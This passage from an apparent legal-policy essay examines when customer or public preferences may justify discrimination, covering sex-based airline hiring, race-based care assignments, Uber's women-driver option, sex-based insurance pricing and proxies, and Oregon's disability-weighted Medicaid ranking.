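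Southwest also argued that its primary function was to make a profit. The judge replied that accepting this argument would soon nullify Title VII, because any employer could make it. Even a loss of profits or competitive advantage would not have justified discrimination, since that rule would let struggling firms discriminate but not successful ones. In 1964 the Senate had voted 61 to 30 against an amendment that would have let employers discriminate when they had substantial evidence that it would benefit their business or its goodwill. Southwest's defence was also weaker because its own advertising had "nurtured" the customer preference it relied on.

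Judge Higginbotham contrasted Southwest with the Wynn Oil Company, which wanted a man as its international marketing director. In 1979 a federal court in California accepted that clients in Latin America and South-East Asia would not do business with a woman. *Diaz* had left room for this defence. But an appeals court rejected it in 1981, the same year as the Southwest ruling. In the appeals court's view, a prejudice does not become a job requirement merely because the employer would lose business by going against it.

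### Actors, nurses and prison guards

The EEOC allows employers to consider customers' preferences where one sex is necessary for "authenticity or genuineness", as with an actor or actress. Judge Higginbotham thought the same reasoning covered jobs that mainly provide sexual entertainment, such as topless dancing. In these jobs, the worker's sex is part of what the customer pays for.

This explanation depends on how one describes the business. The restaurant chain Hooters says that sex appeal is part of what it sells. Perkins notes in *Title VII's Limits* that no court appears to have ruled authoritatively on whether this entitles it to hire only waitresses. In 1997, Hooters settled a lawsuit brought by male applicants it had rejected.

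Courts have allowed hospitals and nursing homes to assign carers by sex to protect patients' bodily privacy, even though a man can wash a patient as competently as a woman can. Patients have an interest in who sees and touches their naked bodies, and courts have recognised the same interest in some prison cases. Airline passengers have no comparable interest in the sex of the cabin crew.

Perkins cites legal scholars who regard the privacy exceptions as customer preference in disguise. She herself objects that judges often decide these cases by "common sense" about men and women, and that this tends to preserve whatever people currently consider normal. The airline cases support her objection. Judge Fulton relied on "common sense", as well as Berne's testimony, when he found that airlines had to take account of passengers' special psychological needs.

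### Patients who refuse carers of another race

Some nursing home residents ask for carers of their own sex, and others ask for carers of their own race. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit explained why an employer may agree to the first kind of request but not the second. Brenda Chaney, a black nursing assistant in Indiana, received a daily assignment sheet with a note that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants). She once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague to help. A lower court ruled for the home without a trial, but the Seventh Circuit reversed, holding that assigning staff by race had helped to create a racially hostile workplace.

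The nursing home pointed out that courts let patients choose the sex of their carers. The Seventh Circuit replied that undressing in front of the opposite sex affects a privacy interest that has nothing to do with race. It noted that the law tolerates single-sex changing rooms but not white-only ones. This comparison explains little, because racially segregated facilities were once normal too, and people who used them may also have felt uncomfortable about sharing.

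A better explanation is what the request implies about the worker. A woman who wants another woman to bathe her need not think less of men, and a man can make the equivalent request. A resident who refuses all black carers treats them as unfit to touch her. Her refusal also covers help that isn't intimate, such as getting her up from the floor or bringing her lunch. Bodily privacy would not justify refusing a man's help with those tasks either.

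The home also relied on an Indiana regulation that gives residents the right to choose who provides their care. The court thought this might require the home to let in a white carer whom a resident had hired at her own expense, but not to assign its own staff by race. Federal law would override the regulation if the two conflicted. The home could have told residents about its non-discrimination policy before admitting them, tried to change their behaviour, or let any employee ask for protection from an abusive resident. These measures would have put the burden on the prejudiced residents instead of restricting black employees' work.

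The court that ruled for Chaney later ruled against the EEOC in another racial harassment case. It distinguished her situation and found that the harassment was not severe or pervasive enough, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Loses Big At The Seventh Circuit In Systemic Race Discrimination Case*.

### Customers' wishes in European law

The European Court of Justice has also refused to let customers' wishes justify direct discrimination. In April 2005 a director of Feryn, a Belgian door installer, said publicly that the company would not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes, according to the law firm Thompsons' *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV*. He denied being racist. He said Belgians burgled houses just as often, but people were scared.

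Belgium's equality body took the company to court, and the case reached the European Court of Justice. As the Equal Rights Trust's *Discrimination without an Actual Victim in ECJ Judgment* reports, the court ruled on the meaning of direct discrimination in July 2008. It held that the public statement was itself direct discrimination under the EU's race directive, even without an identifiable victim, because it was likely to deter people from applying. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the court, had argued that the customers' hostility was irrelevant and, if real, only showed that the market would not end discrimination by itself.

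Henrard, a law professor in Rotterdam, argued that the court should give broader and more systematic rulings than it had in *Feryn*. The court dealt more directly with customers' wishes in *Bougnaoui* (2017). Micropole, a French IT company, had dismissed the engineer Asma Bougnaoui after a client objected to her headscarf and asked for "no veil next time". EU law allows a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", which is similar to the American exception but can also apply to race. The court held that the nature or context of the work must objectively dictate such a requirement, and that an employer's willingness to satisfy a customer is not enough.

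On the same day, however, the court ruled in *Achbita* that a company may in principle ban staff who deal with customers from wearing any visible political, philosophical or religious signs. It accepted that wanting to appear neutral to customers is a legitimate aim. Such a ban may be indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify, whereas dismissing one woman because a client dislikes her headscarf is harder to defend. Customers' dislike of headscarves can still affect who gets hired if the employer turns it into a general rule. In 2021 the court tightened the test by requiring employers to show a genuine need for the rule.

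### Women who ask for women drivers

Ride-hailing apps now act automatically on customers' preferences about their driver's sex. In March 2026 Uber launched a nationwide feature that lets women ask for women drivers and women drivers ask for women passengers. According to AP's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US*, a passenger can request a woman for a single trip, book one in advance, or choose a setting that makes a woman driver more likely but does not guarantee one. Lyft has had a similar programme since 2023, which also covers non-binary people, according to Courthouse News.

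Two male drivers sued Uber in California in November 2025, and others sued Lyft. The Uber drivers' lawyers, Consovoy McCarthy, set out the case in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* (2025). The Unruh Act forbids Californian businesses to discriminate by sex, and the drivers argued that it applies whatever the motive. They sought at least $4,000 for each affected man. According to the complaint, Uber delayed the feature in the United States because of the legal risk and launched it first in countries where companies could apply for exemptions from discrimination law.

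The drivers said the feature reinforces a stereotype of men as dangerous. They also calculated that women, who are about a fifth of Uber's drivers, could reach all its passengers, while men could reach only half. This overstates the restriction, since men can still drive any woman who doesn't use the feature, and some who do. Men may not lose many trips overall if women drive about as much as before. When a woman driver takes a passenger who asked for a woman, she is unavailable to someone else, who will probably get a man. The main effect may be on which trips men get, but Uber would still be sorting its drivers by sex.

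Uber defended the option on safety grounds, telling the court that women drivers and passengers had long asked for it because it would make them feel safer. AP reports that Uber recorded 2,717 sexual assaults on American trips in 2021 and 2022, a tiny fraction of all trips. In February 2026 a federal jury held Uber legally responsible in a case brought by an Arizona woman who said her driver had raped her, and Uber was ordered to pay her $8.5 million.

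The courts have not settled the drivers' claims. Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge sent them to arbitration in May 2026. The drivers said this prevented them from seeking relief for all male drivers, and asked the judge to dismiss both cases. He dismissed the cases but left the drivers free to sue again. *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (Kim, 2026) reports that male passengers had filed a separate proposed class action against Uber in April.

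The Heritage Foundation's *Uber's New "Women Preferences" Program Violates Civil Rights Law* suggests that male drivers may also have a claim under Title VII. They would first have to establish that they are employees, which Uber denies. Even then, Uber would have a stronger defence than Pan Am had. The Fifth Circuit described safe transport as an airline's primary function, and the same could be said of a taxi service. Uber could also argue that it cannot identify in advance the few men who will assault a passenger, whereas Pan Am's similar argument about hiring concerned only who would be pleasant company. Uber's feature also leaves men free to do the job. But almost all men can drive women safely, so Uber could not show that men as a group are unable to do the work.

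Fear is not enough to justify the feature, since Feryn's director said that his customers were afraid too. But he also said that immigrants were no more likely than Belgians to burgle a house. Men do commit most sexual assaults, so women who ask for a woman driver are responding to a real difference in risk. The drivers may reply that a passenger can infer almost nothing from that difference about the particular man who would have picked her up. Insurers face the same objection when they set prices by sex, even if their averages are accurate.

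## Insurance: which risk factors the public accepts and the law forbids

Insurers sort customers into groups and charge each group according to the claims they expect from it, a practice called risk-based pricing. Sex has long been one of the factors they use. Men cause more serious road accidents, so insurers have charged them more for car insurance. Women live longer, so their pensions cost more to provide. American and European courts have restricted pricing by sex without disputing these statistics. Most people in recent surveys consider sex an unfair basis for a premium, so the public may have supported these rulings, unlike the ruling against Pan Am.

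### Separate and pooled premiums

Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each year 10 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women make a claim, and the average claim costs €5,000. The expected cost per customer is

men: 0.10 × €5,000 = €500

women: 0.06 × €5,000 = €300

Leaving aside overheads and profit, the insurer can charge men €500 a year and women €300. If the law requires a single price, the insurer must still raise €800,000 from the same 2,000 people, so everyone pays €400. Each man pays €100 less and each woman €100 more.

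The single price stays at €400 only if the mix of customers stays the same. If half the women decide the insurance isn't worth €400 and drop it, the insurer has to cover €650,000 of claims with premiums from 1,500 people, and the premium rises to about €433. More women may then leave. Economists call this adverse selection. It is less of a danger when people have to buy insurance, as most drivers do, or when a ban covers every insurer, so customers have no cheaper competitor to switch to.

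Careful drivers get no discount for being careful, whether insurers set separate prices for men and women or charge both the same. With separate prices, a cautious man pays €500 and a reckless woman pays €300, while with a single price both pay €400. To charge them according to their own risk, the insurer would need to know how they drive.

### Pension contributions in Los Angeles

The U.S. Supreme Court considered pricing by sex in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid the same monthly pension to retired men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women would collect it for longer on average, the department took 14.84 per cent more from their pay than from men's. Female employees sued under Title VII, the law that Celio Diaz had used against Pan Am.

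Both sides agreed that women as a group live longer than men. The Court ruled for the women anyway, because Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual". Many of the women would die younger than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and received nothing extra in retirement.

The department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men because men would subsidise women. The cost to each man would have been small, because the department employed about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. If everyone had earned the same and the 14.84 per cent difference had matched the true difference in cost, equal contributions would have raised men's payments by about 2.5 per cent and lowered women's by about 11 per cent.

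The Court replied that all group insurance involves subsidies. Healthy people pay towards the treatment of sick people, and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones, who tend to live longer. The Court wrote that "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other". The department had also applied its principle inconsistently, since it charged women as much as men for a death-benefit plan, which is worth less to people who live longer.

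The Court also compared sex with race. A white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby. If accurate mortality tables could justify deducting more from women's pay, they could also justify deducting more from white employees' pay, which Title VII plainly forbids. Allowing the deduction by sex but not by race therefore requires a reason other than accuracy.

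The Court's emphasis on individuals is less convincing as a general principle. Insurers that price by postcode or occupation also judge people by group averages, and they have little choice, because nobody knows in advance who will make a claim. Sex must therefore differ in some other way, and for the Court the difference was that Congress had put it on the same list as race and national origin. That reason is enough for judges applying a statute, but legislators need another one to decide what belongs on the list.

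Some supporters of the department warned of adverse selection, predicting that men would leave the pension plan if they had to pay as much as women. A man could leave the plan only by leaving his job. The department had charged men and women equally since 1975, after California changed its law, and could not point to any men who had left as a result.

The ruling applied to employers, and the Court said it did not intend to revolutionise the insurance industry. An employer could still give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the best pension available on the open market, where a woman might get less per month than a man. The Court also refused to order refunds. It thought that refunds on this scale could devastate pension funds, and that the department could reasonably have believed its plan was lawful.

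### The European ban on pricing by sex

European law went further and applied to the insurers themselves. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women in new contracts. But it let governments make exemptions where sex was a "determining factor" in the risk and where accurate, published data supported the difference. According to European Commission guidelines (2011), every member state let insurers use sex to price life insurance.

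The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged their country's exemption. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats* that the part of the directive permitting such exemptions would be invalid from 21 December 2012.

The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, argued that charging men and women different prices was not discrimination, because they presented different risks and so were not in comparable situations. The court replied that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The purpose of this directive was to make premiums equal, so it treated men and women as comparable. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose.

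The court's argument is narrow and seems to leave room for a temporary exemption. The court did not fault the insurers' statistics or say that sound statistics could never justify a difference in price.

Kokott (2010), the court's adviser on the case, had made a broader argument in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*. She accepted that insurers must sort people into groups, but thought that some groupings should be forbidden. For example, she thought it would clearly be wrong to set health premiums by skin colour, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it. She saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination, because sex, like race, is inseparable from the person and outside their control, and does not change naturally over a lifetime as age does.

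Kokott also argued that sex was a "substitute criterion" for the real causes of risk. How long people live depends on their work, diet, drug use and exercise, among other things. Insurers used sex because it was easier to record. She did not think that this convenience, or the prospect of higher premiums for some customers, could justify direct discrimination. None of the parties had claimed that equal prices would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

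Her argument about causes works better for some risks than for others. If men have more accidents because they drive faster, an insurer can try to measure speed. But if women live longer partly for biological reasons, information about diet and work will not explain the whole difference. Her comparison with race would still apply, however, and the directive already required insurers to spread the cost of pregnancy across both sexes, even though only women become pregnant.

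The *Report on the implementation of the Test Achats ruling into national legislation* (2014), by the EU insurance authority EIOPA, found that 25 of the 28 member states had changed their laws by December 2013. Iceland and Norway, which the ruling did not bind, intended to follow it. Insurers did not have to set equal prices at the average of the old ones. France told life insurers that used sex-based mortality tables to choose the "most prudent" calculation. If that meant charging everyone the higher of the two old prices, one sex would pay more and the other would pay the same as before.

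In its *Reaction to European gender ruling*, the insurers' federation Insurance Europe expressed disappointment and complained that the decision challenged the basic principles of risk-based pricing. EWL and AGE, which represent women and older people, presented the ruling as a success in *ECJ ruling against sex discrimination in insurances key victory for women's rights* (2011). Every government and EU institution that took part in the case had defended the exemption. None of this shows what most Europeans thought, so it would be wrong to assume that the court overrode a popular preference.

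### Which factors people consider fair

American opinion is better documented. The Insurance Research Council's *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors* reports a survey of 1,500 adults in May 2023. A majority considered 11 of the 14 car insurance factors in the survey fair, led by traffic convictions (85 per cent), past claims (76 per cent) and data from a device that records how a person drives (75 per cent). The three without a majority were education (45 per cent), sex (42 per cent) and marital status (41 per cent). These percentages exclude people who answered "don't know".

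Insurance companies fund the council and have an interest in showing that people accept their methods. The finding that 58 per cent considered the use of sex unfair is therefore more convincing. The Consumer Federation of America, which campaigns for tighter regulation of premiums, got a similar result from an earlier poll of 1,010 adults. According to its *Consumers disapprove of factors in setting auto insurance pricing*, respondents rejected the use of sex, credit scores, education, occupation, postcode and a lack of previous insurance. They accepted the use of age, and 87 per cent approved of charging people more for accidents they had caused.

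People object to pricing by sex even when told that it predicts claims. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) told a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults that an insurer's statistical analysis had found each factor to be predictive, then asked how fair it was to use. Sex ranked near the bottom for fairness, close to race. Some participants did not believe the statistics, but most objections were for other reasons.

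Participants usually called a factor fair if they could see why it would be connected to the outcome. For example, 75 per cent thought it was fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33 per cent thought it was fair for a lender to use them. The most common complaint was that a factor lumped together people who deserved different treatment. Half accepted data on hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 per cent accepted data on when people drive. One participant explained that a person on the road at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

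In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court instead objected to treating an individual as a member of a sex, even when the generalisation about the sex was true. Kiviat's participants had no general objection to group averages, as long as the people in a group seemed alike in the ways that mattered. Their test would rule out charging more for night driving, even though night drivers are not a protected group.

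*Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance* (Dixon and Anderson, 2024), a survey of American adults for the research institute RAND, found more support for factors that people can control and that are directly relevant to the risk. As Bell (2024) reports, more than 60 per cent would charge heavy drinkers, smokers and users of illegal drugs more for health insurance, and about 45 per cent would charge obese people more. Fewer than 30 per cent would set health premiums by sex, age or race. Only 6 per cent would charge more for certain genetic disorders, according to Claims Journal (2024).

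Sympathy for people who cannot afford the premium can also outweigh risk. About two-thirds of those surveyed supported higher premiums for homes more likely to flood, but support fell below 40 per cent when the owner had a low income and few assets. Self-interest does not fully explain the answers, because older people favoured risk-based pricing more than younger people did, although it would often cost them more in health insurance.

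American law does not consistently follow these opinions. Many states let car insurers price by sex, which most people in the surveys consider unfair. Federal law lets health insurers charge by age, which most people in the RAND survey oppose. A state that banned pricing by sex would therefore correct its insurers' practice, probably without overriding its citizens' stated preferences. Age is harder to judge, because the public seems to accept it for car insurance and reject it for health insurance.

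A more recent European survey also found little support for pricing by sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults to rate the fairness of insurance practices from 1 to 5. For car insurance, pricing by sex averaged about 1.7, compared with 2.1 for postcode and 2.8 for age. Only the price of the car (3.2) and tracking how the customer drives (3.3) scored above the neutral midpoint. But the Netherlands had banned sex-based premiums more than a decade earlier, and people may have grown used to the ban, so we can't infer from the survey whether the Dutch supported it in 2011.

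Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone can call an insurance product unfair and still buy it because it is cheaper.

### Credit scores in lending and car insurance

People judge credit scores differently depending on who uses them. Among Kiviat's participants, 68 per cent thought it fair for lenders to use them, but only 36 per cent thought it fair for car insurers.

Kiviat let people answer "neither fair nor unfair", so some of the 64 per cent who did not call credit scores fair may have been neutral. If 28 per cent of all participants were neutral, for example, leaving them out would raise the share calling credit scores fair from 36 to 50 per cent (0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.5). A survey with no neutral answer could therefore find more support for the same practice.

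The way a survey describes the practice could also affect the answers. Kiviat told participants that the insurer would charge more to people with a higher predicted risk, or refuse to insure them. An insurer could describe the same practice as a discount for people with good credit, but if it needs to collect the same total, that discount means a higher price for everyone else.

People's beliefs about control may matter as well. The Insurance Research Council's *Public Opinions on Credit Scoring and the Use of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2022) reports that most of the more than 7,000 respondents to an online survey thought it would be easy to improve their credit score. Some of Kiviat's participants pointed out that medical bills can ruin a person's credit. Others could not see what a missed card payment had to do with driving. People who think their score is easy to improve have a reason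 to consider credit scores fair, while the objections from Kiviat's participants are reasons to reject them.

A regulator who banned credit scores in car insurance would go against the 36 per cent who called them fair, but probably not against a majority. Kiviat did not tell her participants whether any factor would raise prices for a particular race or sex, so the figure does not reflect what people would think if they knew who would pay more. She suggested this as a question for further research.

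### How a proxy undoes a ban

An insurer can stop using sex and still charge men and women very different prices. The earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women can show how, if 900 of the men and 100 of the women are builders and everyone else is a nurse. Occupation has no effect on their driving, so a man costs the insurer €500 on average and a woman €300 in either job.

The insurer deletes the column for sex and lets a model set prices from occupation. Since most builders are men, the average builder costs

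0.9 × €500 + 0.1 × €300 = €480

and the average nurse costs €320. The model charges those amounts.

| Customer | Number | Priced by sex | Single price | Priced by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | 900 | €500 | €400 | €480 |
| Male nurse | 100 | €500 | €400 | €320 |
| Female builder | 100 | €300 | €400 | €480 |
| Female nurse | 900 | €300 | €400 | €320 |

Men now pay €464 on average and women €336, so the proxy has restored €128, or 64 per cent, of the original €200 difference. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the model only reflects the fact that builders make more claims.

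The female builder does worst. She pays €480, more than she would with a single price and far more than if the insurer used her sex openly. Replacing sex with a proxy therefore hurts some members of the group that the original statistics favoured.

When the two groups are the same size and the proxy identifies both equally well, the share of the gap that it restores is

(2a − 1)²

where a is the proportion of people whose sex the proxy correctly indicates. If a is 0.5, the proxy is no better than a coin toss and restores nothing. At 0.9 it restores 64 per cent, and at 0.99 about 96 per cent. A single variable will rarely be that informative, but a model that combines occupation, type of car, shopping habits and many other details could come much closer than any one of them.

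Some factors differ between the sexes without being proxies in this sense. Suppose men drive further than women, and people who drive further have more accidents. If an insurer charges by the mile, men will pay more on average, but a woman who drives as far as a man will pay the same as he does. Kokott wanted insurers to use this kind of pricing instead of pricing by sex. A remaining gap between men's and women's average premiums therefore does not by itself show that insurers are evading a ban.

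The European Commission's guidance makes a similar distinction. According to EIOPA's summary, insurers may use factors correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". One way to check this is to compare people of the same sex. In the example, male builders cost insurers no more than male nurses, and female builders no more than female nurses, so occupation is not a true risk factor. Mileage would be one if, within each sex, people who drove further made more claims.

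An insurer needs to know its customers' sex to make this comparison. The guidance lets insurers keep collecting the information and use it for internal pricing, provided it doesn't lead to different prices for individual men and women. Deleting the information would make proxies harder to find, though it might look like stricter compliance.

Insurers that use a poor proxy may also break the law on indirect discrimination. Mondaq's *Guidelines on the practical impact of the Test-Achats judgment* notes that this law remains in force even though the ruling dealt only with sex as a risk factor. The legal test differs from the statistical one, however, because an insurer might be able to justify a factor that disadvantages one sex.

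The Dutch survey gives some idea of how people react when they learn about a proxy. Respondents rated a life insurer that charged more in poor neighbourhoods, because poorer people die younger, at about 2.2 out of 5 for fairness. The score was 2.0 for a second version, which added that people with a migration background would pay more on average as a result. The difference was small, perhaps because most people already considered the practice unfair.

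The EU's AI Act does little to change this. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, most of its relevant rules apply only to health and life insurance, so few cover car insurance. Even for health and life insurance, the Act does not ban or clearly regulate the practices in the survey. The EU's data protection law may help more, since it can limit the data insurers collect, requires some transparency and restricts certain fully automated decisions. But it does not prohibit insurers from searching large datasets for new risk factors.

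Some Dutch car insurers have charged people more if their house number included a letter, such as 10A. In the survey, this scored 1.5 for fairness, slightly lower than pricing by sex. Discrimination law does not protect people with a letter in their house number, so they could challenge the higher price under it only by showing that the price put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

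## Oregon's health plan: a public survey overruled by disability law

In 1990 Oregon surveyed residents by telephone about how good or bad life would be with various symptoms and disabilities. The state used their answers to help decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, objecting mainly to the data. The European judges who stopped insurers pricing by sex, by contrast, had not disputed the insurers' statistics.

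Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, it planned to rank treatments by importance and pay only for those above a cut-off that depended on the budget. The governor appointed a Health Services Commission, which compiled the list.

### From telephone ratings to a ranked list

*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) examined the survey for Congress. Interviewers called about 4,500 random phone numbers and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to imagine living permanently with limitations such as needing a wheelchair, or with one of 23 symptoms, and to score each situation from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).

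The commission converted each score into an amount to subtract from perfect health. If someone gave the best possible health 90 points and trouble talking 72, the amount for trouble talking was (90 − 72) ÷ 100 = 0.18. The commission then averaged these amounts over all respondents. The average was 0.055 for wearing glasses and 0.373 for needing a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control, about the same as for permanent stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea (0.370). Being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else had the highest average, 0.560.

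Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduced the agency's main evaluation of the plan, which describes what the commission did with these numbers. It divided medical care into 709 pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. For each pair, groups of health care providers estimated how likely patients were to be dead, healthy or living with particular problems five years later, with and without treatment. The commission combined the two sets of figures as follows:

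value of an outcome = 1 − the amounts for its limitations and symptoms

net benefit = average value with treatment − average value without treatment

The averages weight each outcome by its probability, and death has a value of 0. For example, surgery for children with chronic ear infections raised the average from 0.72 to 0.96, a net benefit of 0.24.

In May 1990 the commission released a draft list that ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, but it later abandoned that method. For the final list, a year later, it sorted pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories in light of public hearings and meetings. Within each category it ranked the pairs by net benefit. The commissioners then moved many pairs by hand. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

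### How a low rating lowers a treatment's rank

Suppose two diseases kill every untreated patient, and each has a treatment that saves everyone who receives it. The first treatment restores perfect health, so its net benefit is 1 − 0 = 1. The second leaves patients needing a wheelchair, so its net benefit is (1 − 0.373) − 0 = 0.627. If each costs $30,000 and adds 30 years of life, the first costs $1,000 per year of healthy life. The second costs $30,000 ÷ (0.627 × 30), or about $1,595, so it would have ranked lower on the 1990 draft.

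The second treatment would also have ranked lower on the final list. The top category was for acute, fatal conditions from which treatment brought full recovery. The commission defined full recovery as at least 90 per cent of survivors having no symptoms, or a benefit of at least 0.9. The second treatment meets neither test, so it would have gone into the third category, below maternity care. It would probably still have been covered, because Oregon considered both the first and third categories essential. A low score mattered more for treatments near the cut-off.

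The list ranked treatments rather than patients, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to an operation as anyone else. It discounted treatments whose patients would typically be left with a disability.

### Why the health department refused

The plan needed approval from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) because it departed from the usual Medicaid rules. HHS (1992) refused under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which had taken effect for state programmes that year. The department concluded that the list rested "in substantial part" on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

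Its main evidence was the telephone survey, which it thought "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". Researchers had found that people without a disability systematically underrate the quality of life of people who have that disability. Oregon's own commission had acknowledged that people who had experienced a problem considered it less severe than people who had not.

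Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The Office of Technology Assessment's evaluation partly supports them, because it found that net benefit had "surprisingly little effect" on a treatment's final position. The commissioners' final review alone had moved 53 per cent of the condition-treatment pairs by at least 25 places. But HHS pointed to Oregon's own analysis, which showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant would move more than 120 services, about one in six, by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161. The survey therefore made a substantial difference, even if the commissioners' judgment made a larger one.

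HHS also objected that the commissioners had adjusted the list to reflect community values, including "quality of life" and "ability to function", which the department thought openly favoured people without disabilities. The plan covered liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol. Oregon had given no medical reason for the difference, such as a lower success rate, so HHS concluded that the plan was excluding people because of alcoholism, which the department treated as a disability. It raised similar concerns about the refusal of life support to some extremely premature babies.

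HHS said Oregon could ration care by cost or by any other neutral factor that did not take disability into account or particularly exclude disabled people. The department cited a 1985 Supreme Court decision that allowed a state to cut the number of hospital days it covered from 20 to 14. It told Oregon to redo the ranking without starting from the survey or using the two community values.

Oregon dropped the survey ratings and submitted a revised plan, which the Clinton administration approved in March 1993. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* notes that the new administration still had concerns about the ADA and asked for further changes, based on a Justice Department opinion from January. The first list took effect in February 1994.

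Oregon later reintroduced health-related quality of life in another form. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* describes a new formula that scored treatments partly by their effect on "healthy life years" and suffering. In 2024 Terdal thanked members of a state House committee for supporting a bill to ban quality-adjusted life years from the ranking. Medicaid covers the first 469 of the list's 660 lines, according to the State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview*.

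### Whose ratings should count

The survey shows that experience affects people's ratings. The 922 respondents who had never needed a walker or wheelchair subtracted 0.385 for it on average, while the 78 who had needed one subtracted 0.238. The Office of Technology Assessment found a statistically significant difference for 12 of the limitations and symptoms, and in all 12 the people with experience gave the more favourable rating.

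This supports the department's view that the public's ratings partly reflected ignorance. But "experience" could include a few weeks on a walker after an operation, so the 78 were not necessarily disabled. The gap could exist because people who use wheelchairs know that life in one is better than others imagine, or because they have lowered their expectations, in which case their ratings could understate what they have lost.

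Using experienced people's ratings would also have put some treatments for disabled people at a disadvantage. The table applies both sets of ratings to three imaginary treatments that always succeed.

| Treatment | Net benefit: never needed a walker or wheelchair | Net benefit: have needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a life and restores full health | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Saves a life but leaves the patient in a wheelchair | 0.615 | 0.762 |
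| Enables a wheelchair user to walk | 0.385 | 0.238 |

When people rate life in a wheelchair more highly, saving someone who will need one counts as a larger benefit, and making a wheelchair unnecessary counts as a smaller one. The Office of Technology Assessment found that using ratings from people who had experienced a condition would usually move a treatment down Oregon's list. The change would have moved 45 condition-treatment pairs by at least 10 places. Three treatments would have gained coverage and three would have lost it.

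The table also illustrates the main argument against the refusal, which is that any measure of health benefit has to rate states of health. If life in a wheelchair counted as equal to perfect health, enabling someone to walk would have no measured benefit. The department's objection to "ability to function" has the same problem, because restoring function is the purpose of a hip replacement. A state could avoid rating disability by ranking treatments only by cost and deaths prevented, but then it would have no reason to pay for most treatments that relieve pain or restore movement.

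HHS rejected any method that would "intentionally ration health care resources by associating quality of life considerations with disabilities". That wording covers more than a discount on saving lives, which weakens the possible reply that a state can meet the department's objection by refusing to apply such a discount while still valuing improvements in health.

Oregon's defenders could also object that the refusal discarded democratic input. The survey reached a random sample of residents, while the state's 47 community meetings drew only about 1,000 people, roughly two-thirds of whom worked in health care. Dropping the survey therefore removed the most representative part of the consultation and left more to the appointed commissioners' judgment. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* proposes that courts balance the ADA against Oregon's health law when the two conflict.

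The survey was weaker evidence of public opinion than its sample suggests. About 38 per cent of respondents gave logically inconsistent answers. Some rated being in a wheelchair controlled by someone else as worse than being in one and also needing help to eat or use the toilet. Half of the respondents living in poverty gave at least one inconsistent answer, so the survey was least reliable for the people most likely to depend on the list. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Oregon should not yet use the ratings to set priorities.

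The format of the questions also affected the results. In the 1970s, researchers in San Diego had asked people about similar conditions for the scale that Oregon adapted. Their scale subtracted only 0.060 for using a wheelchair without help, compared with Oregon's 0.373. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the difference might arise because Oregon compared this limitation with perfect health, but compared several others with a state that was already impaired. The San Diego scale also subtracted 0.333 for a paralysed or missing limb, which Oregon's respondents may have included in their rating of the wheelchair.

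A more basic problem is that the interviewers never asked whether Oregon should give lower priority to a treatment because it leaves patients disabled. They told respondents that the information would help the state plan health programmes, then asked how they would feel about having various conditions themselves. Someone can dread needing a wheelchair and still think that saving a person who will need one is as important as saving anyone else. Oregon's respondents, like Pan Am's passengers, had not necessarily endorsed how others used their answers. The refusal overrode their ratings, but the survey is no evidence that it overrode a rule most Oregonians wanted. The same caution applies to software that learns priorities from survey answers.

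The values "quality of life" and "ability to function" were closer to endorsed principles, because the commissioners believed the community wanted them from the health system. But the people who attended the meetings were too unrepresentative to show that most residents agreed.

### The rules on quality-adjusted life years in 2026

The usual measure of this kind is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a rating of the person's health. If a year in a wheelchair is worth 0.627, a drug that gives a wheelchair user ten more years produces 6.27 QALYs. The same drug would produce 10 QALYs for someone in perfect health. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, objects that QALYs place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives, and that insurers have used them to decide what to cover.

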